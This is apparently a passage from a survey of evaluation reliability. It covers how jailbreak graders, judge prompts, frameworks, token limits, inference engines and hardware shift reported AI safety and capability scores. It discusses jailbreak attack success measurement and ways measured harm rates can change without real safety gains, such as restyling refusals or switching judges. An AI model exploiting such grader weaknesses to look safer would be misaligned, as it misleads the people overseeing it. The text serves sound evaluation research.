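| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
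| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

On Qwen's answers, the compliance rate ranges from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader, and the non-refusal rate from 38.4% to 61.4%. Bin Safi stresses that the highest compliance rate is almost 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate is only 1.6 times the lowest. In percentage points, though, the ranges are nearly equal, at 23.8 and 23.0. The ratio matters because someone who sees 1.0% will conclude that the attacks hardly ever work on this model, while 24.8% means that about one in four succeeds.

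Random variation in the grading explains very little of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi used as a reference but not as ground truth, labelled each answer three times. Its three labels disagreed on 12.1% of Qwen's answers, but the disagreements largely cancelled out, and the compliance rate it measured stayed between 16.6% and 17.0% in all three passes.

Gemma complied less often than Qwen under all eight graders, by 0.8 to 6.6 points, so the order of the two models is stable as long as the same grader scores both. But if an evaluator had graded Qwen's answers with Llama 3.3 70B and later graded Gemma's with Claude Opus 5, the compliance rates would be 12.2% and 19.9%. Gemma would look 7.7 points worse, even though both graders give it a lower rate than Qwen. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, partly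 because its graders change.

### How refusals hide a missing class

Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of Gemma's 900 answers as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of them. An evaluator who checked only the agreement rate, and not the class counts, might well have accepted it as a cheaper substitute for the reference grader.

| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
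| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

The reference grader labelled 644 of the 900 answers (71.6%) as refusals. A program that labelled every answer "refuse" would therefore have agreed with it 71.6% of the time. Llama agreed with it 78.0% of the time, only 6.4 percentage points more. Of the 128 answers that the reference grader labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 96 "evasive" and 32 "refuse".

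Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B made the same kind of error, putting most of the compliant answers in the adjacent class, "evasive". A 7B Mistral model that Bin Safi added later did the same, recognising 2 of 152 compliant answers from Qwen and none of the 128 from Gemma. The pattern also held for the three original small graders on 100 new requests and on answers from a third model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Grader size doesn't fully explain the pattern, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

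Counting how often a grader uses each label takes little effort and needs no human labels. Bin Safi turned these counts into a rule that flags a grader if it uses a label at most a third as often as a comparison grader does. For each label, the comparison grader is the one with the second-highest count among graders that beat the always-refuse program. Using the highest count would be risky because one poor grader labelled 435 of Qwen's 900 answers as compliance, and compared with that, even Llama 3.3 70B would have seemed to use the label too rarely.

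The rule only applies if some grader uses the label for at least 10% of the answers. On Phi-4-mini's answers, the largest compliance count in the comparison was 77 of 900, or 8.6%, so the rule did not apply, although the small graders were again missing most of the compliance. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests would also fall below the 10% threshold, so for the safest models an evaluator has to read a sample of the answers labelled "evasive".

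### Rulings on the rubric

Someone has to decide how to label answers that a rubric doesn't clearly cover. For instance, a model asked how to steal card data may explain how to protect it. Bin Safi ruled that such answers count as evasive rather than as refusals. In Claude Opus 5's labels of Qwen's answers, this ruling raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 51.2%. A rule for empty answers then lowered the rate by 0.8 points, and a pass that reconciled three labelling sessions raised it by 8.2. The final rate of 58.7% is 16.3 points above the first, although the answers were identical. The compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, because nearly all the label changes were between refusal and evasion.

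Bin Safi attributes all 16.3 points to decisions about the rubric, which slightly overstates their effect. Reconciling sessions makes a grader more consistent but doesn't change any definition, and the instructions for that step showed which way the earlier labels had leaned. The 8.9-point change from the first ruling is the cleanest measure of the effect of changing the definition. Either definition is reasonable, depending on whether a developer wants to know if the model declined or if the user got help with a crime.

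### Comparing graders with people

Regrading alone can show that graders disagree but not which of them is right, so Bin Safi asked volunteers to label about 90 to 100 answers from each model and weighted the results to represent all 900. Based on these labels, Qwen complied 27.1% of the time (95% interval 22.0% to 32.2%) and Gemma 28.2% (18.8% to 40.8%). Both rates are higher than those from any of the eight graders on the same samples.

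However, the volunteers had a looser standard. They were told to judge whether the person got what they wanted, even briefly and even if the information was common knowledge, whereas the graders' rubric required specific, actionable detail. This difference must explain some of the gap. Two volunteers who labelled the same answers chose the same class only 85.0% of the time for Qwen and 78.9% for Gemma. The samples are large enough to show that the small graders missed most of the compliance, but too small to rank the better graders or to confirm that Gemma complies less than Qwen.

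The study has other limits. The graders had to reply with a single word, and Bin Safi didn't test classifiers trained for the task, rubrics with only two classes, or prompts that let a grader reason first. No one checked whether the "compliant" answers would work in practice.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) covers two of those gaps. It compares a trained classifier and three prompted models as graders on 596 answers from the validation set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The graders answered only "yes" or "no". In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the hit rate. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures, which imply that people considered about 270 of the 596 answers (45%) harmful.

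| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same 596 answers could therefore be reported as 53% or 3%, depending on the grader. The classifier overstates the harm somewhat, and the prompted models miss between a third and nearly all of it. The prompted models had no "evasive" class to choose, so Bin Safi's four-class rubric can't be the only reason small models fail to detect compliance.

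Gao's results are too narrow to support the general contrast Gao draws between classifiers and prompted judges. All three prompted models are small and received only the first 512 tokens of each answer, and Gao didn't tune their instructions. The classifier, however, was tested on the data set its own developers built to validate it.

A stronger prompted judge does much better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common grading methods on two other sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the methods need a general-purpose model as the judge, and Mu used a version of Qwen3.8 27B for all five. On the first set, of 400 answers, JADES, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing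 the answer is, matched them 89.5% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

On the second set, which has 330 answers and no refusals, JADES reached 95.2%. JailbreakBench's method, which asks the same judge model for one overall verdict, reached 85.5%. The two differed more in precision, since 35% of the answers that JailbreakBench's method flagged were false alarms. Naming the judge model is therefore not enough to identify a grader. JADES and the first data set came from the same work, which could have favoured JADES on that set, but it also led on the second.

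### Accuracy that depends on the model

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges. Their results were much more pessimistic, with many of the judges performing close to chance. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for the 27B version of Gemma.

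The same classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test and 88% accurate in Mu's, but those tests used a different kind of answer. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that another automated judge had flagged, rightly or wrongly, as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. For the accuracy figures, they also balanced the sample so that half the answers were harmful and guessing would score 50%. "Near chance" therefore describes the classifier's accuracy on these flagged answers and is a poor guide to its error rate over a whole test, which includes clear refusals that are easy to grade.

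Those doubtful answers still matter because a small difference between two releases may depend on them. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful. Much of the sample came from attacks that try each request many times, and more tries produce more false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, 100 harmless answers to the same request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Allowing more tries in a new version of a test therefore raises the score even for a model that never does anything harmful.

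For a comparison of two models, the gap between the judge's 45% and 58% accuracy is more troubling than the low level of both. The judge, the requests and the attack method were the same, and only the model that wrote the answers differed. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader's errors cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, an error they rarely made on other models. If a developer trained the next release to refuse in a more ordinary way, its measured attack success rate would fall without any gain in safety.

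### When the grader changes the ranking

One of the judges that ranked Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders was a set of rules, and the other was a language model. Rewording a single judge's instructions can also reverse a ranking. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, stored one answer from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer with 12 versions of the instructions, all of which defined harm in the same way. Six versions told the judge to assess the answer claim by claim, and six asked for one overall verdict.

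With one of the claim-by-claim versions, the Chinese model GLM-5 gave harmful answers to 26.6% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 19.4%. With one of the overall versions, the figures were 15.0% for GLM-5 and 16.8% for Claude, so GLM-5 went from 7.2 points worse than Claude to 1.8 points better.

A lead of 1.8 points on 400 requests is within the noise, so the reversal by itself is weak evidence. The change in the gap between the two models is more convincing because it appears throughout Zhang's results. GLM-5 looked worse with all six claim-by-claim versions, by 2.1 to 7.2 points. With the six overall versions, the models were nearly tied, and GLM-5 ranged from 1.8 points better to 1.2 points worse. A developer who switched from claim-by-claim to overall instructions could report that a competitor's lead had disappeared.

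The scores themselves varied even more than the gaps between models. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most swings like this came from wordings that a reader would consider equivalent. DeepSeek still ranked last with all 12 versions, so a large enough difference between models remains whichever wording is used.

Much of the instability also came from one kind of request. Verdicts on the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree on whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the instructions apparently swayed the judge's verdicts. Zhang had no human labels, so the data can't show which version was most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded its own answers along with those of its competitors.

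Tests of general quality show similar reversals with newer models. In *ProactBench* (2026), which measures how well models anticipate what a user needs, GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 graded the same answers on a sample of 50 dialogues, both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. This is consistent with judges favouring related models, though GPT-5.5 kept its lead under all three judges on one narrower skill. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measured how often a single randomly chosen judge would pick a different winner from the one chosen by a whole panel. This happened in more than half of the repetitions on one benchmark and in 20% on another.

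### How well capable graders agree

A developer could reply that nobody should use an 8B model as a safety judge, and that the problem mostly disappears with better ones. Bin Safi's data partly support this. Removing the three small graders reduces the ratio between the highest and lowest compliance rates from 22–86 to 1.7–2.8, depending on the set of answers.

The best evidence for the reply comes from *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how models recognise and respond to physical risks, such as those in a robot's surroundings. GPT-5 was the original judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash regraded the stored answers of five models, no score moved by more than 1.5 points. But Gemini's grades changed the order of three models whose scores lay within 1.9 points of one another, and the benchmark's own 4B model dropped from second place to fourth in that part of the test. The judges had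 reference answers and fixed criteria for each part of the response, so they had far less to interpret than a judge deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded.

On jailbreaks, changing the grader can still nearly double a score. Replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 5 as the grader would raise Qwen's compliance rate from 12.2% to 22.0%, and neither grader is a weak model. Non-refusal rates also still varied by 10.5 to 22.3 points among the remaining graders. Zhang's 24-point swing came from a single capable judge.

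*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports error rates for a carefully selected grader. This combination of judges had the best balance among the candidates and was tuned to miss few harmful answers, yet it missed 16.4% of them and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. If these rates applied equally to two models with true harmful rates of 5% and 15%, the observed scores would be 40.2% and 44.8%. The absolute scores would be almost meaningless, and the gap between the models would shrink from ten points to less than five. The benchmark therefore grades each system relative to a fixed reference, which removes some of the shared error. Its developers warn that the errors may differ between systems and not fully cancel.

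Agreement among good graders wouldn't prove them right either. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their graders agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels. Graders often learn from similar data, so they may make the same mistakes. The reply holds for the most extreme gaps, which come from weak graders that nobody needs to use, but it doesn't justify comparing two scores a few points apart when different capable graders produced them.

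### Rescoring, human labels and correction

The most direct remedy is to regrade the old model's stored answers with the new grader. Suppose the old model scored 90% with the old grader and the new model scored 84% with the new grader. If the old model's answers score 86% with the new grader, then four points of the six-point drop came from the change of grader.

An evaluator can also run the old grader on the new model's answers. If those answers score 88%, the new grader is four points stricter on both models' answers, and the gap between the models is two points with either grader. If they score 84%, the new grader is stricter only on the old model's answers, and the gap is six points with the old grader but two with the new one. People then have to read the answers that the two graders scored differently.

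Rescoring puts both models under one grader but leaves that grader's errors in place. To deal with those, an evaluator needs human labels, preferably for a random sample of each model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method, PPI++, that uses such a sample directly:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

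The weight λ depends on how informative the grader is. Suppose people label 12% of a 100-answer sample harmful, while the grader labels 9% of that sample and 10% of all 500 answers harmful. With λ at 1, the corrected rate is 12 + (10 − 9), or 13%. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and only the human sample counts, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. The method doesn't assume that the grader errs equally on different models, but people have to label a new sample for every release.

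The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of error rates, but it fails for the worst graders. Measured against the reference, Llama 3.1 8B had hit and false-alarm rates of zero on Gemma's answers, so the formula would divide by zero. For Gemma 2 9B, the correction would turn a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of about 28 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless independent human labels are available.

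Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the 45% that people found. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so the correction is unreliable for comparing an old model with a much safer successor. If the successor gave harmful answers to only 5% of requests, a classifier with the same hit and false-alarm rates would report about 20%, and multiplying by the old precision of 0.835 would leave 17%. The correction also can't recover the harmful answers that a grader with low recall has missed.

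*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment. Software confirms some violations, which gives a lower bound, and a judge reviews the remaining runs. The main results are the lower bound and the total, uncorrected for the judge's errors. *ScopeBench* reports a corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, because the judge's error rates come from a small pilot audit.

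### Why regrading cannot show that a model changed

Regrading one model's answers with different graders can only show differences between the graders, because the model's weights stay the same. Regrading two models' answers with one grader compares the models, but the answers still come from two different runs. In the example above, the two-point gap that remained after rescoring may have come from the new weights, a new system prompt, another scaffold, different test items or a filter in front of the model. A gap of zero would be just as ambiguous, because a stricter system prompt could offset a less cautious model.

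The evaluator needs new answers to separate these causes. If the old model is still available, the evaluator can run both models in the same setup. If the developer has retired it, the evaluator can rebuild the old setup, run the new model there, and have one grader mark the new and stored answers. This measures the effect of the new model in the old setup, but only if the old prompts, tools, test items and sampling settings were kept along with the answers.

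## Repeated runs of one model in different frameworks and laboratories

Evaluators can measure the effect of a new setup directly by running one model on the same items in both the old and new setups. Unlike regrading, this also measures the effects of changes in the framework and hardware.

A difference between the two scores is only informative if it exceeds the variation between runs in a single setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured that variation with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix faults in real software. The score for one model in one scaffold differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same model in the same setup can differ by four points.

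### METR's new tasks and new framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, changed two parts of its setup together in January 2026. Its best-known score is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the agent several times on each task, and fits a curve to the results:

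success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the curve predicts success in 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. It also replaced Vivaria, a framework it had built in 2023, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

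The published horizons then changed, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and o3's from 94 to 121, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the trend became steeper. Among models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time shrank from 165 days to 131. A reader who compared only these two doubling times might think AI progress had sped up by about a quarter.

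METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and noise between runs, and only a relatively small share to the framework. To check the framework's share, it compared Vivaria and Inspect using five models on the old tasks and three of those models on the new tasks. The table gives the estimated horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
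|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

Three models have results for both the old and new tasks in both frameworks. For o3, the change of tasks clearly mattered more than the change of framework. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, while switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely moved with either change. For GPT-4o, switching frameworks cut the horizon by 35% on the old tasks, as much as the new tasks did in Vivaria.

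METR also compared the success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. If the tests were independent, two significant results out of five would occur by chance about 2% of the time. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The comparison therefore covers changes in the scaffold and prompts as well as the framework. METR's main scaffolds in Vivaria were Triframe and Modular, and it later replaced Modular with ReAct, which closely resembles it.

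GPT-5 was not among the models in the parallel runs, so nobody can tell how much of its 76-minute rise came from the tasks, the framework or noise. The same is true of the old GPT-4 version that fell by 57%. METR's general explanation is plausible for GPT-5 but less certain for that GPT-4 version, because GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, lost the most from the change of framework.

### What the wide intervals leave open

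METR's confidence intervals are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, the interval is 104 to 1,285 minutes in Vivaria and 106 to 1,258 in Inspect. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own results and recalculating the horizon each time to see how much it varies. It resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs, so the intervals mostly show how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks.

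That uncertainty is right for estimating how capable Opus 4.5 is at software work in general. It is much too wide for comparing two frameworks on the same tasks, because a task that happens to suit Opus 4.5 suits it in both frameworks. METR points out that the intervals overstate the variation between runs. The new horizons generally lie within the old intervals, but this is weak evidence that the framework made no difference, since even GPT-4o's horizon, which fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, stayed well within its old interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes.

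The task-by-task tests avoid this problem, but they concern success rates rather than horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% when the framework changed, though its scores did not differ significantly. Noise may explain the whole rise, but the data don't exclude a real effect large enough to matter to someone tracking the doubling time.

METR reports that the new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but adds that this interval assumes an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new collections share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new trend estimates a slightly different quantity, which is a change of estimand by the standards of Chouldechova and colleagues.

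### A correction to the curve

On March 3, 2026, METR changed its published horizons again, this time by correcting only the statistical model it fits to the agents' existing results. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. Removing the effect of this penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR, and changed those of earlier models less.

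A flatter curve gives the strongest models longer estimated horizons because the collection has few tasks that they reliably fail. It has no task longer than about 30 hours, so the shape of the curve at the far end depends heavily on results elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and pushed the 50% point further out. When METR recoded every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the recoded results were strictly better.

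METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The selection of tasks remained the largest source of uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that a handful of optimisation problems, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good, caused the difference. Training on the public tasks could also have caused it, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

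Two later reanalyses help to show which findings are reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate, so the trend can be reliable despite large errors in individual models' horizons.

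The correction matters more to a developer that ties safeguards to a fixed horizon than to someone who follows the trend. For example, a model with a published horizon of 10 hours might exceed an 8.5-hour threshold before the correction but not after it.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR had often heard the objection that its simple scaffolds underestimate models, because Anthropic and OpenAI put a great deal of work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared its default scaffolds with these products by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

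ReAct is the same kind of simple loop that Gringras tested. Triframe prompts the model for advice before each step, generates several possible actions, has the model rate them, and carries out the best one. Codex is also a simple loop, but it has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start additional agents to search or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds and instruct the model to keep to-do lists.

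Claude Code produced a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is almost even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, a result that favors Triframe, but not significantly. These percentages measure how often one scaffold came out ahead in the resampled data, not by how much. They are evidence against a large advantage for the commercial products on METR's tasks, but they don't show that the scaffolds are equivalent.

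METR read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the default scaffold, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces. It rescored those runs, which changed some of the results. Since METR checked only tasks on which the commercial products had done badly, it was more likely to find faults that hurt them than faults that hurt its own scaffolds. This bias should have favoured the commercial products, so the finding that they didn't come out ahead is more convincing.

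Another possible explanation was that the products needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. The success rate of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The comparison also put the products at a disadvantage in other ways. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the better of its two scaffolds for that model. Developers also built Claude Code and Codex for work with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help when there was no user. METR thinks that better prompts might moderately improve both products' performance, and that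 a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex could have done better there.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that leaderboards report larger scaffold effects. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% and 55.4% on the same coding test with different scaffolds. METR's result holds for two models on METR's tasks, and METR only guesses that it probably applies to other recent models.

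### Three institutes and one model

A model's score can differ between laboratories even when they all intend to run the same test. In autumn 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and that the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five points.

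The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and to the limit on output length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom. Singapore's first score would have made the model appear to fail one problem in ten, when the true rate was closer to one in 26.

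Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows how much the token limit and the rule for finding the final answer can each change a score. With a limit of 8 tokens, Qwen3-8B got 0.08% of GSM8K problems right, because the software cut off every answer before it was finished. The score rose to 51.55% at 256 tokens, 92.04% at 512 and 93.18% at 1,024. In a separate test, Verma applied different rules for finding the final number to the same stored answers, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Recording the share of cut-off answers takes almost no effort, and a share well above zero is a useful warning that the token limit may be affecting the score.

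The remaining 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores may or may not be noise. The published uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.5 points match the standard errors expected for GSM8K's 1,319 problems, so the gap is about twice its standard error. Comparing the answers problem by problem would show more clearly whether the gap is noise. The British team may also have used different worked examples. Agreement after debugging can hide shared mistakes, because teams tend to investigate only the results that disagree.

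The institutes also tested the model on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about short texts, including some that the text doesn't answer. They deliberately used different prompts and scored the answers on a scale that combines precision and recall. The model scored 73.3 with the British team's basic instructions, 77.5 when the Singaporean team added four examples to basic instructions, and 82.7 when the American team used step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions.

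Each score is a fair result for its own prompt, and no bug caused the 9.4-point spread. The spread shows how much an evaluator's effort can add to a measured ability. The design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the instructions, because the American team changed both.

### The later joint exercises

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' second exercise, which tested the safety of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages in early 2025, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia also ran them in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different software and hardware. The team based its results on one run per language because three trial runs in English and two in Japanese were consistent enough, but it recommends several runs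 for all languages in future.

The exercise showed that human graders can also differ between laboratories. The tested model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The English annotator considered the answer too vague to help an offender, but the French annotator considered it detailed enough. However, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers.

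Automated grading created a larger distortion. In the Japanese version of one 400-prompt set, people judged 81 of the first model's answers and 30 of the second's unacceptable. The judge model flagged only 41 and 11 of these, and it flagged no acceptable answers. This reduced the gap between the two models' rates of unacceptable answers from 12.8 percentage points to 7.5.

The third exercise, on agents, was better designed to isolate causes. For its cybersecurity part, the UK, Australian and EU teams first ran two anonymised open-weight models in a shared baseline setup, with the same temperature, tools, ten attempts per task and limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then changed a different setting, such as the temperature or the available tools, and held the others constant in nearly every variation. Without the shared baseline, a difference between two laboratories' usual practices could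 be mistaken for the effect of a setting that one of them had changed.

Most of these changes turned out not to matter much. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool. Higher temperatures reduced the success of Model E but not of Model F. (The summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names the models the other way round, but the full report's detailed results point to Model E.)

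The apparent interaction between model and temperature may come from the setup rather than the weights, because the two models also had different sampling settings. The software restricted Model F to its most likely tokens at every step but did not restrict Model E. A higher temperature could therefore make Model E produce improbable tokens that the software excluded for Model F. A report that listed only the temperature would give readers no reason to suspect this.

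On Cybench, the harder of the two test sets, doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes for Model E, even though the model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It mostly spent the extra tokens on unproductive searches. In Verma's mathematics test, by contrast, a higher limit rescued nearly every answer. Only a second run with a higher limit can show whether a model failed because it ran out of tokens.

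Faulty test environments were harder to dismiss. The models encountered bugs in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, and UK AISI notes that more capable models would probably have found those routes. The same fault can therefore lower a weak model's score without affecting a strong model's, so fixing it between releases would shrink the measured progress.

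### Serving software, hardware and computing resources

When a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can test the lowest layer of the setup, the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and calculates each token. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in five engines and a reference implementation, with the same prompts, numerical format, graphics processor and temperature of zero. GSM8K scores for a small version of DeepSeek R1 ranged from 61.9% in the engine Ollama to 78.5% in the reference implementation. On a jailbreak test, the same model's attack success rate varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks.

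The largest gap was 16.6 points, and most of it came from hidden default settings rather than arithmetic. Ollama penalized repeated tokens, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. It also inserted a marker at the start of the prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Pape and colleagues tested the two corrections separately, and the gains probably overlap because they add up to 19.1 points, which is more than the gap.

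Differences in rounding remained after such corrections and moved scores by up to 3.5 points on a science test of 198 questions, with no consistent direction. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K answers also differed between Ollama and the reference in 27% of cases, although the scores differed by only 16.6 points.

Changing the graphics processor mattered much less. When Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on NVIDIA L40 processors instead of H100s, no engine's score changed by more than one point for either of the two models they tried. These models have at most 30 billion parameters, and the main tests handled one request at a time, so the results may not apply to a large commercial service. Still, they suggest that an evaluator should check the engine's settings before attributing a score change to the processor.

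Hardware affects scores more directly in agent tests because the agent also uses the computer it is working on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 2026 experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The company had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing for technical reasons. Its system shut down a task as soon as the task exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

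Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap at all. The technical failure rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, technical failures dropped to 2.1% but success rates changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost four points while technical failures fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was solving tasks it couldn't have solved under the tighter limits.

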